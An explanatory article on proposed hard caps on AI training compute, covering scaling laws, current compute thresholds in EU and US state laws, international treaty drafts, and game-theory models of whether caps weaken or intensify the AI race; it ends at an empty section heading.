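# Hard Caps on Training Compute and the Incentive to Race in AI

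## Training compute, thresholds and caps

A hard cap on training compute is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train an AI system. Training above the limit is illegal, regardless of the system's safety test results or the developer's safeguards. Supporters of a cap want to slow the race among companies and states to build the most capable AI, and they argue that limiting what the winner can build also makes winning less valuable. As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted such a cap. Several have adopted a milder rule, the compute threshold, under which developers who exceed a set amount of training compute take on duties such as reporting but may continue training.

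### What training compute is

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, computers run data through the network (usually text cut into word fragments called tokens), compare the network's predictions with the data, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication.

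A FLOP count is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Writers often confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), spells out FLOPs as operations per second, although the laws it covers set their thresholds in total operations.

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. A network with 300 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, so 10,000 of them would finish the training in a little over seven weeks.

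After pretraining, the long first stage on broad data, developers usually train the model further. This post-training can use reinforcement learning, for example, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. What a rule covers depends partly on whether it counts post-training. Running the finished model is called inference, and the operations this takes are inference compute. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model in the example would have to write some 30 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training. A cap on training compute does not count inference compute.

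### Why more compute has meant more capability

A language model's error falls in a regular way as training compute grows, provided that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger network and more data. In simple form the relation, known as a scaling law, is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here C is training compute and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. E is the minimum loss, which no amount of compute can lower because language is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to past training runs.

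Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 1.70, α is 0.15, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 2.00, which is 0.30 above the floor. Ten times the compute shrinks that gap to 0.21, and a hundred times shrinks it to 0.15. Halving the gap again takes another hundredfold increase in compute. A loss of 2.00 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. That number falls to 6.4 at 10^26 FLOP, and is about 5.5 at the floor.

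A hundredfold increase in compute brings more than a small improvement in prediction. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, points out that success on simple measures such as word prediction has, somewhat surprisingly, led to competence at many tasks for which nobody trained the model directly. Aguirre thought it nearly certain that larger models trained with more compute would have new capabilities, but hard to predict which ones. Developers acted on the same expectation. By Aguirre's account, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 100-million-fold in ten years, to roughly 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

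The relation is a pattern in past results and not a law of nature, a criticism recorded in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals. Its constants also hold only for particular methods, so when algorithms improve, the same compute yields a lower loss. And pretraining is no longer the only way to improve a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, relied on the belief that ever larger pretraining runs are the main driver of progress, and that recent events had undermined this belief. A rule built on the relation can therefore be badly placed, which does more harm with a cap than with a threshold, because a misplaced cap either outlaws harmless systems or permits the ones it was meant to stop, while a misplaced threshold imposes paperwork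 on the wrong developers.

### The race and its prize

An AI race is a contest in which developers or states move faster than they otherwise would because they expect their rivals to do the same. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, cites Ian Hogarth, then chair of the British government's AI taskforce, who described the companies as knowing that their systems could be highly dangerous but being unable to stop racing. States face similar pressure. Scholefield and colleagues prefer international agreements to domestic rules partly because states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety. Winning the race is official policy in the United States, where, according to CSIS, the Trump administration has focused on beating other countries, above all China.

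The prize is what a competitor expects to gain by being first or furthest ahead. It includes revenue for a company and military and economic strength for a state, but the larger part is what more advanced systems might bring. Several leading companies have said that their goal is AI at least as good as humans across nearly all tasks. Aguirre warns that systems beyond that level would concentrate vast economic, social and political power in a few private hands, perhaps more than nation states hold. A competitor who expects to own such a system can see that power as a gain. Aguirre also notes that an AI able to do AI research and engineering would dramatically speed up further improvement. If so, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing, which makes second place look much worse than in an ordinary market.

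### Tests, thresholds and caps

One option for governments that want to restrain such a race, or at least its dangers, is to base their rules on capability tests, which evaluate what a trained model can do and determine whether its development or release may continue. American policy moved slightly in this direction in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reported to have found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release, but CSIS reports that the order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme.

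Tests have the advantage of examining a model's behaviour directly, but nobody yet knows how to make them reliable or complete. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and that testers cannot foresee every way a system might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Testing a finished model also happens only after the developer has paid for it and possesses it.

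A compute threshold can be applied before training begins, because a developer can calculate the size of a training run in advance. Large runs also need large numbers of specialized chips, which outsiders can in principle detect and count. Regulators mostly use the threshold as a first filter to identify models that warrant closer examination, often through a capability test.

A hard cap is also set in training compute, but it prohibits systems above the limit instead of triggering closer scrutiny. Miotti's draft treaty contains both a threshold and a cap. Above 10^21 FLOP, states would have to regulate developers, who would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit the development, possession and use of the system for both civilian and military purposes, and no individual developer could earn an exemption by passing a test. That cap was already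 well below GPT-4's training compute. The parties would review both figures at least once a year, because better algorithms are expected to make it possible to build dangerous systems with less compute. A future international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

### The thresholds now in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and pose systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that their model does not belong in the category, as the European Commission's *Article 52* page explains. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which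 postponed duties for many high-risk uses of AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The compute threshold is unchanged on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026. Under that text, the Commission must adjust the threshold when more efficient algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the New York Law Journal (2025) gave its starting date as January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. It covers a developer once it has begun a run and intends to pass the threshold. Every covered developer must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the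 state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish, and follow, a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk as a foreseeable contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure but has not yet taken effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Late negotiations brought it close to California's law. Legislators dropped a second condition, a training cost above $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), and cut the largest penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New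 York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

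Estimates of how many models these thresholds cover are partly guesswork, since developers often keep their training figures secret. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and objects that a rule meant for a handful of systems will soon burden a couple of hundred. A hard cap at 10^26 FLOP would make all of those models illegal.

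None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. CSIS compared nine bills, codes and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026 and found them converging on published safety plans and on assessing and reducing risk. The newer state bills don't even require developers to be able to shut a model down completely, as an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed would have. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) similarly describes the three state laws as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

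### From the proposals of 2023 to the drafts of 2026

Proposals for a cap emerged in 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, then argued for indefinite hard limits on the total compute used to train a network and on the speed at which it may run. Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a treaty that would set a ceiling, drawing on the agreements that restrict nuclear and chemical weapons. Others proposed tiered rules, with oversight at the lower tiers and a higher tier in which only a joint international laboratory could train. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed this literature in 2025 and found that most proposals regulated large training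 runs, but only some included a level beyond which nobody could train at all. Under their own draft treaty, auditors would examine developers above a compute threshold, and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt work that they judged too risky. Later that year researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks), returned to outright prohibition with a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs. Drafts in the US Congress in 2026 took a different approach. The Great American AI Act, a House draft, would adopt the 10^26 figure as a definition, according to Maldonado. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House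 plan to override the states' AI laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to stop a model it considers unsafe, based on a judgment about the model rather than on the compute used to train it.

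## How a ceiling on compute could remove the prize

If the government could block models it considers unsafe, as the Senate negotiators want, every developer would still have a reason to rush to build a model the government would approve. Advocates of a hard cap hope to weaken that incentive.

### The argument and its conditions

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers and states hurry because they expect whoever first builds much more capable AI to gain far more than those who follow.
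2. Most of that gain would come from systems well beyond today's, above all superintelligence and AI that can take over AI research.
3. Nobody can build such systems without more training compute than the ceiling allows.
4. The ceiling binds every competitor with a serious chance of building them, and the others would discover a breach early enough to stop it.
5. A competitor who obeys the ceiling therefore cannot win the largest part of the prize, and need not fear that a rival will win it.
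6. With less to win and less to fear, each competitor has less reason to hurry or to cut corners on safety.

The fear that others will reach the goal matters here as much as the hope of reaching it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. A developer with that motive would have less reason to continue if nobody else could reach the goal either.

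The argument works only if compute limits capability. If better algorithms or data can substitute for compute, developers can reach the prize without exceeding the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict AI research as well as training, because limiting only one would let capabilities grow through the other.

The ceiling must also be lower than the amount of compute needed to win the prize, and nobody knows what that amount is. Scher and colleagues admit that no one can tell what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they choose a low ceiling. If the ceiling were too high, developers could still win the prize legally and would have the same incentive to race.

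The cap must also cover all serious rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The parties must also be able to detect cheating in time to stop it, which depends on inspecting chips and data centers.

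Steps 5 and 6 depend on what competitors expect, so a ceiling they expect to be brief postpones the race more than it weakens it. A company that discounts future gains at 5% a year values a prize three years away at 86% of what it would be worth today, and would keep hiring and buying chips to be ready. If the prize is thirty years away, the figure falls to 23%. Most drafts provide for eventually lifting the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would keep theirs until researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years, which could take decades.

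### Caps compared with capability tests

Under a capability test, companies can still win the prize by passing. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes how approval might work within one country. Companies would keep competing and keep their methods secret, but would have to convince a regulator that the next step is safe before taking it. Carlsmith regards the continued competition as an advantage. But it also gives companies a reason to race, since the first to gain approval may have the market, or something much larger, to itself for a time.

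Another difficulty is that tests on finished models come late. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre returns to the case for hard limits and warns that a system built at great cost creates enormous pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it. Regulators could avoid this by judging a system before its training begins, but they would then have to predict its abilities. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they settle for compute as "an available proxy" because no one can confidently predict those capabilities.

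Aguirre's case for a bright line distinguishes AI that governments should manage from AI that they should forbid. Aguirre puts today's powerful general systems in the first group, which needs institutions that can handle grey areas, and a runaway to superintelligence in the second, which needs definitions as crisp as possible and limits that outsiders can verify. Inspectors can count compute, but capability has no agreed unit. Scher and colleagues add, drawing on arms control, that a numerical limit avoids disputes over what a qualitative phrase means. They cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

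A numerical limit also requires less disclosure between rivals. Carlsmith points out that an international body could hardly judge an American safety case without seeing valuable American secrets, and that the United States would assume any Chinese staff would pass them on. Aguirre argues that inspectors checking a compute limit might need only readings from the hardware, not direct access to data or models.

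The same simplicity makes a cap inaccurate. *How to not build AGI* calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Aguirre concedes that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent roughly human-level AI that could disrupt society. A hard cap also gives developers no credit for safety work, whereas a test at least rewards those who can pass it by letting them pursue the prize. Carlsmith prefers rules that provide for approval at each stage of development, partly because governments seem less likely to adopt rules that offer no way to get permission.

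The MIRI draft combines a fixed ceiling with case-by-case judgment. Below the ceiling, larger training runs would need inspectors' approval, and the coalition's technical body could pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. That body could also let developers exceed the ceiling for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Each exception brings back some of the judgment that the ceiling was supposed to replace and gives developers something to compete for. The case for a compute cap over a test is therefore strongest between rivals who do not trust each other, and weaker within a country whose regulator can keep secrets and enforce its decisions.

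### Capping effort and capping the prize

Limiting what competitors may put into a race can have the opposite effect from limiting what they can get out of it. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) models two lobbyists competing for a prize such as a government contract. The politician awards it to whoever spends more, and the loser does not get the money back. Economists call this an all-pay auction, and Che and Gale note that it also fits research and development contests.

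Suppose that the prize is worth 10 to the stronger bidder and 4 to the weaker one. The weaker bidder will never spend more than 4, so the stronger could spend 4, win for certain and keep a gain of 6. But if the stronger always spent 4, the weaker would stay out, and the stronger would then have wasted most of the money. Any predictable bid gives the other side a reason to change its own, so in equilibrium (where neither can do better by changing plans alone) both choose their bids at random. The stronger bidder picks any amount between 0 and 4 with equal likelihood, and spends 2 on average. The weaker spends nothing 60% of the time and otherwise picks from the same range, for an average of 0.8. Expected total spending is 2.8. In general, with v₁ for the higher value and v₂ for the lower,

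expected total spending = v₂(v₁ + v₂) / 2v₁

If the government now forbids bids above 1.9, the stronger bidder can no longer deter the weaker one by threatening to spend more. If both spend 1.9, each wins half the time, and the weaker bidder can expect 2 in winnings, more than the 1.9 it spends. Both therefore spend the maximum, and the total rises to 3.8. If the government instead leaves bids uncapped and halves what the prize is worth to each bidder, total spending falls by half, to 1.4.

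| Contest | Expected total spending | Stronger bidder's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Values 10 and 4, no cap | 2.8 | 80% |
| Values 10 and 4, bids capped at 1.9 | 3.8 | 50% |
| Values 10 and 4, bids capped at 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Both values halved, to 5 and 2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Only the higher value halved, to 5 and 4 | 3.6 | 60% |

Competitors in an AI race bid with money, talent and haste. A ceiling on training compute limits one kind of bid, and lowers the value of the prize only if the most valuable systems cannot be built without exceeding the ceiling. Otherwise, it only caps effort. Che and Gale mention in passing that limits on each competitor's research spending could raise total spending and bring the innovation sooner, which is the opposite of what advocates of a compute cap want.

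Even a real cut in the prize can increase spending if it falls unevenly. In the last row of the table, halving the value only for the stronger bidder makes the contest closer, and spending rises from 2.8 to 3.6. A compute ceiling could have this effect if it took most from the country or company with the most chips. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the United States' technological lead.

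A cap on bids can also draw in competitors who would otherwise stay out. Without a cap, only the two bidders who value the prize most spend anything. Suppose a third bidder values the prize at 3.9 and the government caps bids at 1.2. A one-in-three chance of winning is then worth 1.3 to the third bidder, more than the maximum bid, so it joins and the three together spend 3.6. With only the original two, the same cap would have reduced spending to 2.4.

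These results depend on where the cap is set. In the two-bidder example, a cap between 2 and 4 leaves expected spending unchanged, a cap between 1.4 and 2 raises it, and anything lower reduces it. A government that does not know what the prize is worth to the bidders cannot aim for or avoid the harmful range. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, another analysis of the all-pay auction, concludes that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers the total one should expect beforehand. The auction therefore gives little support to the view that caps generally intensify a race, though it suggests that a strict cap is safer than a mild one.

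### Caps that competitors can exceed at a price

Che and Gale's bidders cannot exceed the cap, but in practice some people exceed caps and pay a penalty. Kaplan and Wettstein, in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* (2006), recall that the party of Ehud Barak, who won Israel's 1999 election, was fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance rules. American baseball and basketball teams may exceed the salary cap if they pay a luxury tax.

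Kaplan and Wettstein reworked the auction with a cap that makes high bids more expensive without ruling them out. When both bidders face the same costs, the cap lowers the bids but changes neither total expenditure nor anyone's chance of winning, because each bidder in effect chooses how much to sacrifice, and whoever sacrifices more still wins. In the example, the two would still spend 2 and 0.8 on average, but part of that would go to fines or less efficient ways of competing. A compute cap enforced by an affordable fine would work similarly. Training runs would shrink somewhat, but the effort put into the race would stay the same.

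Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply*, accepted the result but found that it depends on the kind of penalty and on the bidders having similar costs. A money fine has no effect on the total even when costs differ. A penalty that adds the same burden to each bidder's costs without being part of the bid, such as prison, narrows the stronger bidder's relative advantage and raises the expected total cost. The total can also rise when bidders compete with both money and effort and the government caps only money. If the stronger bidder relies more on money, the cap may bind only that bidder, and the weaker one then competes harder. A compute cap would have a similar effect on a leader with many chips whose rival relied on clever researchers. These findings count against ceilings that competitors can pay to exceed or can get around, but not against a ceiling that puts the prize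 out of reach, because the whole exchange assumes that the prize's value stays fixed.

### Do rivals who draw level take more risk?

Competitors can make a race dangerous by neglecting safety to gain speed, as well as by spending more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

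A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the next by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. This gives it a chance of success of about s − Δ, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if s − Δ is larger, which happens when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford precautions up to

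s = Δ / e

and no further, unless Δ is at least as large as e, in which case it can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If a compute cap lets the second team narrow the lead to 0.1, safety falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. On these assumptions, a cap that narrows the gap between rivals makes them take more risk.

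A cap could add to the danger in two other ways. If it lets more teams reach the front, the leader's margin tends to shrink. With µ and e both at 1 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Rivals can also learn from inspections how they stand. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everything. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China. However, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs, and public information is sometimes safer when enmity is low.

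But all these figures hold enmity constant, and a ceiling below the prize should reduce it. In the model, enmity (e) measures how much a team loses when a rival succeeds, as a share of the gap between its own success and a disaster. If a state values its own superintelligence at 100, a rival's at 20 and a disaster at 0, enmity is 0.8. If the ceiling limits the state to a system worth 30, and a rival's system would leave it with 24, enmity falls to 0.2. A lead of 0.1 then allows a safety level of 0.5, the same as before the cap. Whether the race becomes safer or more dangerous depends on which the cap reduces proportionally more, the lead or enmity.

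A weaker system might also do less damage when it fails. If a disaster under the ceiling left the state with 20 instead of 0, enmity in the last example would be 0.6 and safety would drop to about 0.17. Developers would take more risks, with less at stake in each. That may well be an improvement when the alternative is extinction, though the model's probabilities do not reflect it. The model is also very simple, since teams choose once and the winner takes everything. It is useful here for identifying the ceilings that deserve the most suspicion, which are those that let followers catch up while the largest prize remains attainable.

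### What competitors can still win

A ceiling would leave a large commercial prize in place. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier and more than the $16.3 billion of the previous six months (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). At that rate, the company would take in about $68 billion a year. How much of this would survive depends on the ceiling. The MIRI draft forbids new training runs above its limit but allows continued use of existing models, so much of the present business could continue for a time, although developers could not replace those models with larger ones.

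Revenue overstates the prize, since serving customers and training models are expensive. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had returned to an operating loss. Investors who finance such losses presumably expect larger profits later. Under a ceiling, some of those expectations would not be met, but companies would also avoid the cost of ever larger training runs. A market of this size would still reward whoever had the best model the law allowed.

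The argument for a cap can hold even if this competition continues, provided the remaining prize is one that companies would compete for without gambling with everyone's safety. This is in some tension with Aguirre's 2023 claim that people can have nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without crossing the limit. That claim makes a ceiling easier to accept, but it also implies that much of what customers would pay for lies below the ceiling. A cap could leave those benefits in place and still relieve the worst pressure to race only if that pressure comes more from the hope of gaining power over others, or the fear of others gaining it, than from the profits of selling useful services.

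Aguirre also does not rely on the ceiling alone to change what competitors want. *How to not build AGI* supposes that the desire to stop is already widespread, because people understand that superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it to its makers. China and the United States would each have to decide independently against building it, and the agreement would then assure each that the other was keeping to the same decision. On this account, a large part of the prize disappears because beliefs change, and the cap protects those who no longer want to build superintelligence from competitors who still do.

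### The prize for a lone cheat

A competitor who breaks the ceiling while the others obey it can gain more than it could have without a ceiling. The auction gives a rough idea of the temptation. With bids capped at 1.9, the stronger bidder can expect a net gain of 3.1 from obeying. Because the rival is known to stop at 1.9, the stronger bidder could secretly spend slightly more, win for certain and gain almost 8.1, compared with 6 in a contest without a cap. The weaker bidder could do the same and gain almost 2.1, compared with 0.1 from obeying and nothing in a contest without a cap.

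A ceiling that removes most of the prize for honest competitors makes this worse. Let u be what a competitor can earn below the ceiling and V what a successful cheat would win. Let q be the chance that others stop the cheat in time, and P the punishment if they do. Leaving aside the cost of the attempt, cheating does not pay if q is at least

(V − u) / (V + P)

If superintelligence is worth ten times as much as the business below the ceiling, and a cheat who is stopped loses only that business, the others must stop cheats 90% of the time to deter them. If it is worth a hundred times as much, they must stop them 99% of the time. Punishment helps much only if it is comparable in size to the prize. A penalty equal to V lowers the required 99% to about 50%, while one equal to u lowers it only to 98%. Ordinary fines and sanctions are unlikely to be large enough. So the better the ceiling works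 on honest competitors, the more it depends on catching cheats within the breakout time, before they complete the forbidden training run.

The calculation treats success as a pure gain, which it may not be. Carlsmith considers a state that expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it races alone to superintelligence, and 10% if neither it nor its rival races. Suppose this state values a world order of its own making at 1, extinction at 0, and a future shared with its rival at 0.6. Racing alone is then worth 0.5 and mutual restraint 0.54, so the state would keep to the ceiling even if it could cheat undetected. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

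Someone who takes the danger seriously would assign these odds. A government that put the risk of racing alone at 20% would value the attempt at 0.8, well above anything restraint could offer on the same scale. Carlsmith warns that a competitor who doesn't believe in the risk may rush ahead whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. Scher and colleagues foresee a related problem for leaders who keep to the agreement. If they suspected a secret project elsewhere, they might have to weigh the risk that it would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

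## Where the ceiling is set and what counts toward it

Whether a ceiling puts the prize out of reach depends on how high the ceiling is, and the most specific proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. Miotti's 2023 treaty draft and MIRI's 2025 draft both forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would initially cap training at 10^27 FLOP and also limit a system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP/s. At the working speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^27 FLOP in about eight years.

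### The proposed levels and today's models

Each proposal also has a lower level at which oversight begins. The table lists all these levels alongside estimates for known models. Each row covers the range up to the next row.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Proposed level | Models in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti: safeguards required | |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | |
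| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues: ceiling for post-training | |
| 10^24 | Miotti, Scher and colleagues: ceiling | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 | Aguirre: registration | GPT-4 (roughly 10^25) |
| 10^26 | | Claude Fable 5.0 (perhaps 3 × 10^26), Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: ceiling | Anthropic's next large model (perhaps 1.5 × 10^27) |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which explains the numbers in the draft. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

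Figures for the newest models are much less certain. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that an Anthropic co-founder has since confirmed that this includes post-training. The two Anthropic figures in the table are guesses by Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that thread. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of all models have no outside estimate, and that the estimates that do exist can be wrong by a factor of up to 30. With an error that large, Grok 4 could have taken anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, a range that includes values both below and above Aguirre's ceiling.

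If the estimates are about right, a ceiling of 10^27 would permit every model now on the market and block roughly the next generation. A ceiling of 10^24 would forbid any training run larger than about a five-hundredth the size of Grok 4's.

### Why nobody can calibrate the ceiling

The proposals set different ceilings partly because their other safeguards differ. Aguirre's ceiling is a backstop against superintelligence, and licensing rules apply below it. A system that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would need government approval of its safety plan before training, even if it used far less than 10^27 FLOP, and its makers would be strictly liable for harm. Scher and colleagues doubt that regulators could judge such systems, since nobody yet knows how to make them safe. Their proposal therefore relies more on the ceiling.

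No one has measured how much compute is dangerous, so neither number rests on such a measurement. Aguirre notes in Keep the Future Human that 10^27 was more than anyone had used at the time, and that a higher or lower figure might prove justified.

Negotiators cannot derive the ceiling from scaling laws, because the laws predict a model's loss, not what it can do in the world. Researchers have linked loss or compute to scores on standard tests, but those scores may not predict performance on real work. The laws also change whenever methods improve. MIRI thinks researchers might eventually make solid predictions if an agreement really froze methods. Negotiators would have to choose a number before then.

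MIRI acknowledges that its limit of 10^24 is a gamble that this much compute is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It set the limit below the compute used for today's frontier models because companies already say they can't rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and because AI seems to be speeding up AI research. It compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

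That comparison supports a low ceiling, but it would justify 10^23 FLOP just as well. Practical limits keep the thresholds from being set lower. MIRI set the monitoring level at 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Small runs are also harder to notice, since a run of 10^26 FLOP might occupy 100,000 chips and one of 10^24 only 1,000. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24, or about five at the speed developers usually achieve.

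The 2026 disclosures are evidence against Aguirre's higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. Some of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP were among the most capable in the world when released, so their developer reached the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute Aguirre would allow. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic now recommends 10^25 instead of 10^26 as the threshold for regulating large developers, because a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models. If AI that can take over AI research needs less than 10^27 FLOP, developers could legally build it under Aguirre's ceiling, and that part of the incentive to race would remain.

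They are less damaging to the lower ceiling, MIRI's 10^24 FLOP. backslashN calls them really bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute, but Nesov replies that this depends on where the dangerous capabilities begin. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit. How long that margin would last depends on how fast algorithms improve.

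### Models that already exceed the ceiling

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so no government could recall every copy. Miotti's ban on possession and use would still cover these models. The MIRI draft exempts models made before the agreement but limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP. That is 2.5% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and about 0.02% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

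Read literally, this limit applies to each training run, not to the finished model, so a developer could improve an old model through several runs, each just under 10^23. Any run above 10^22 would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse, but smaller runs would not.

Exempting old models also rewards whoever finishes a large one just before the rules begin. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal. Until then, every developer would have a reason to train the biggest model it could afford, since the model would stay legal and later rivals could not match its scale. Announcing a cap could therefore temporarily intensify the race. Aguirre's plan leaves less time for this because it starts with a US request that companies immediately stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Licensing and an international agreement come later.

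### What counts toward the total

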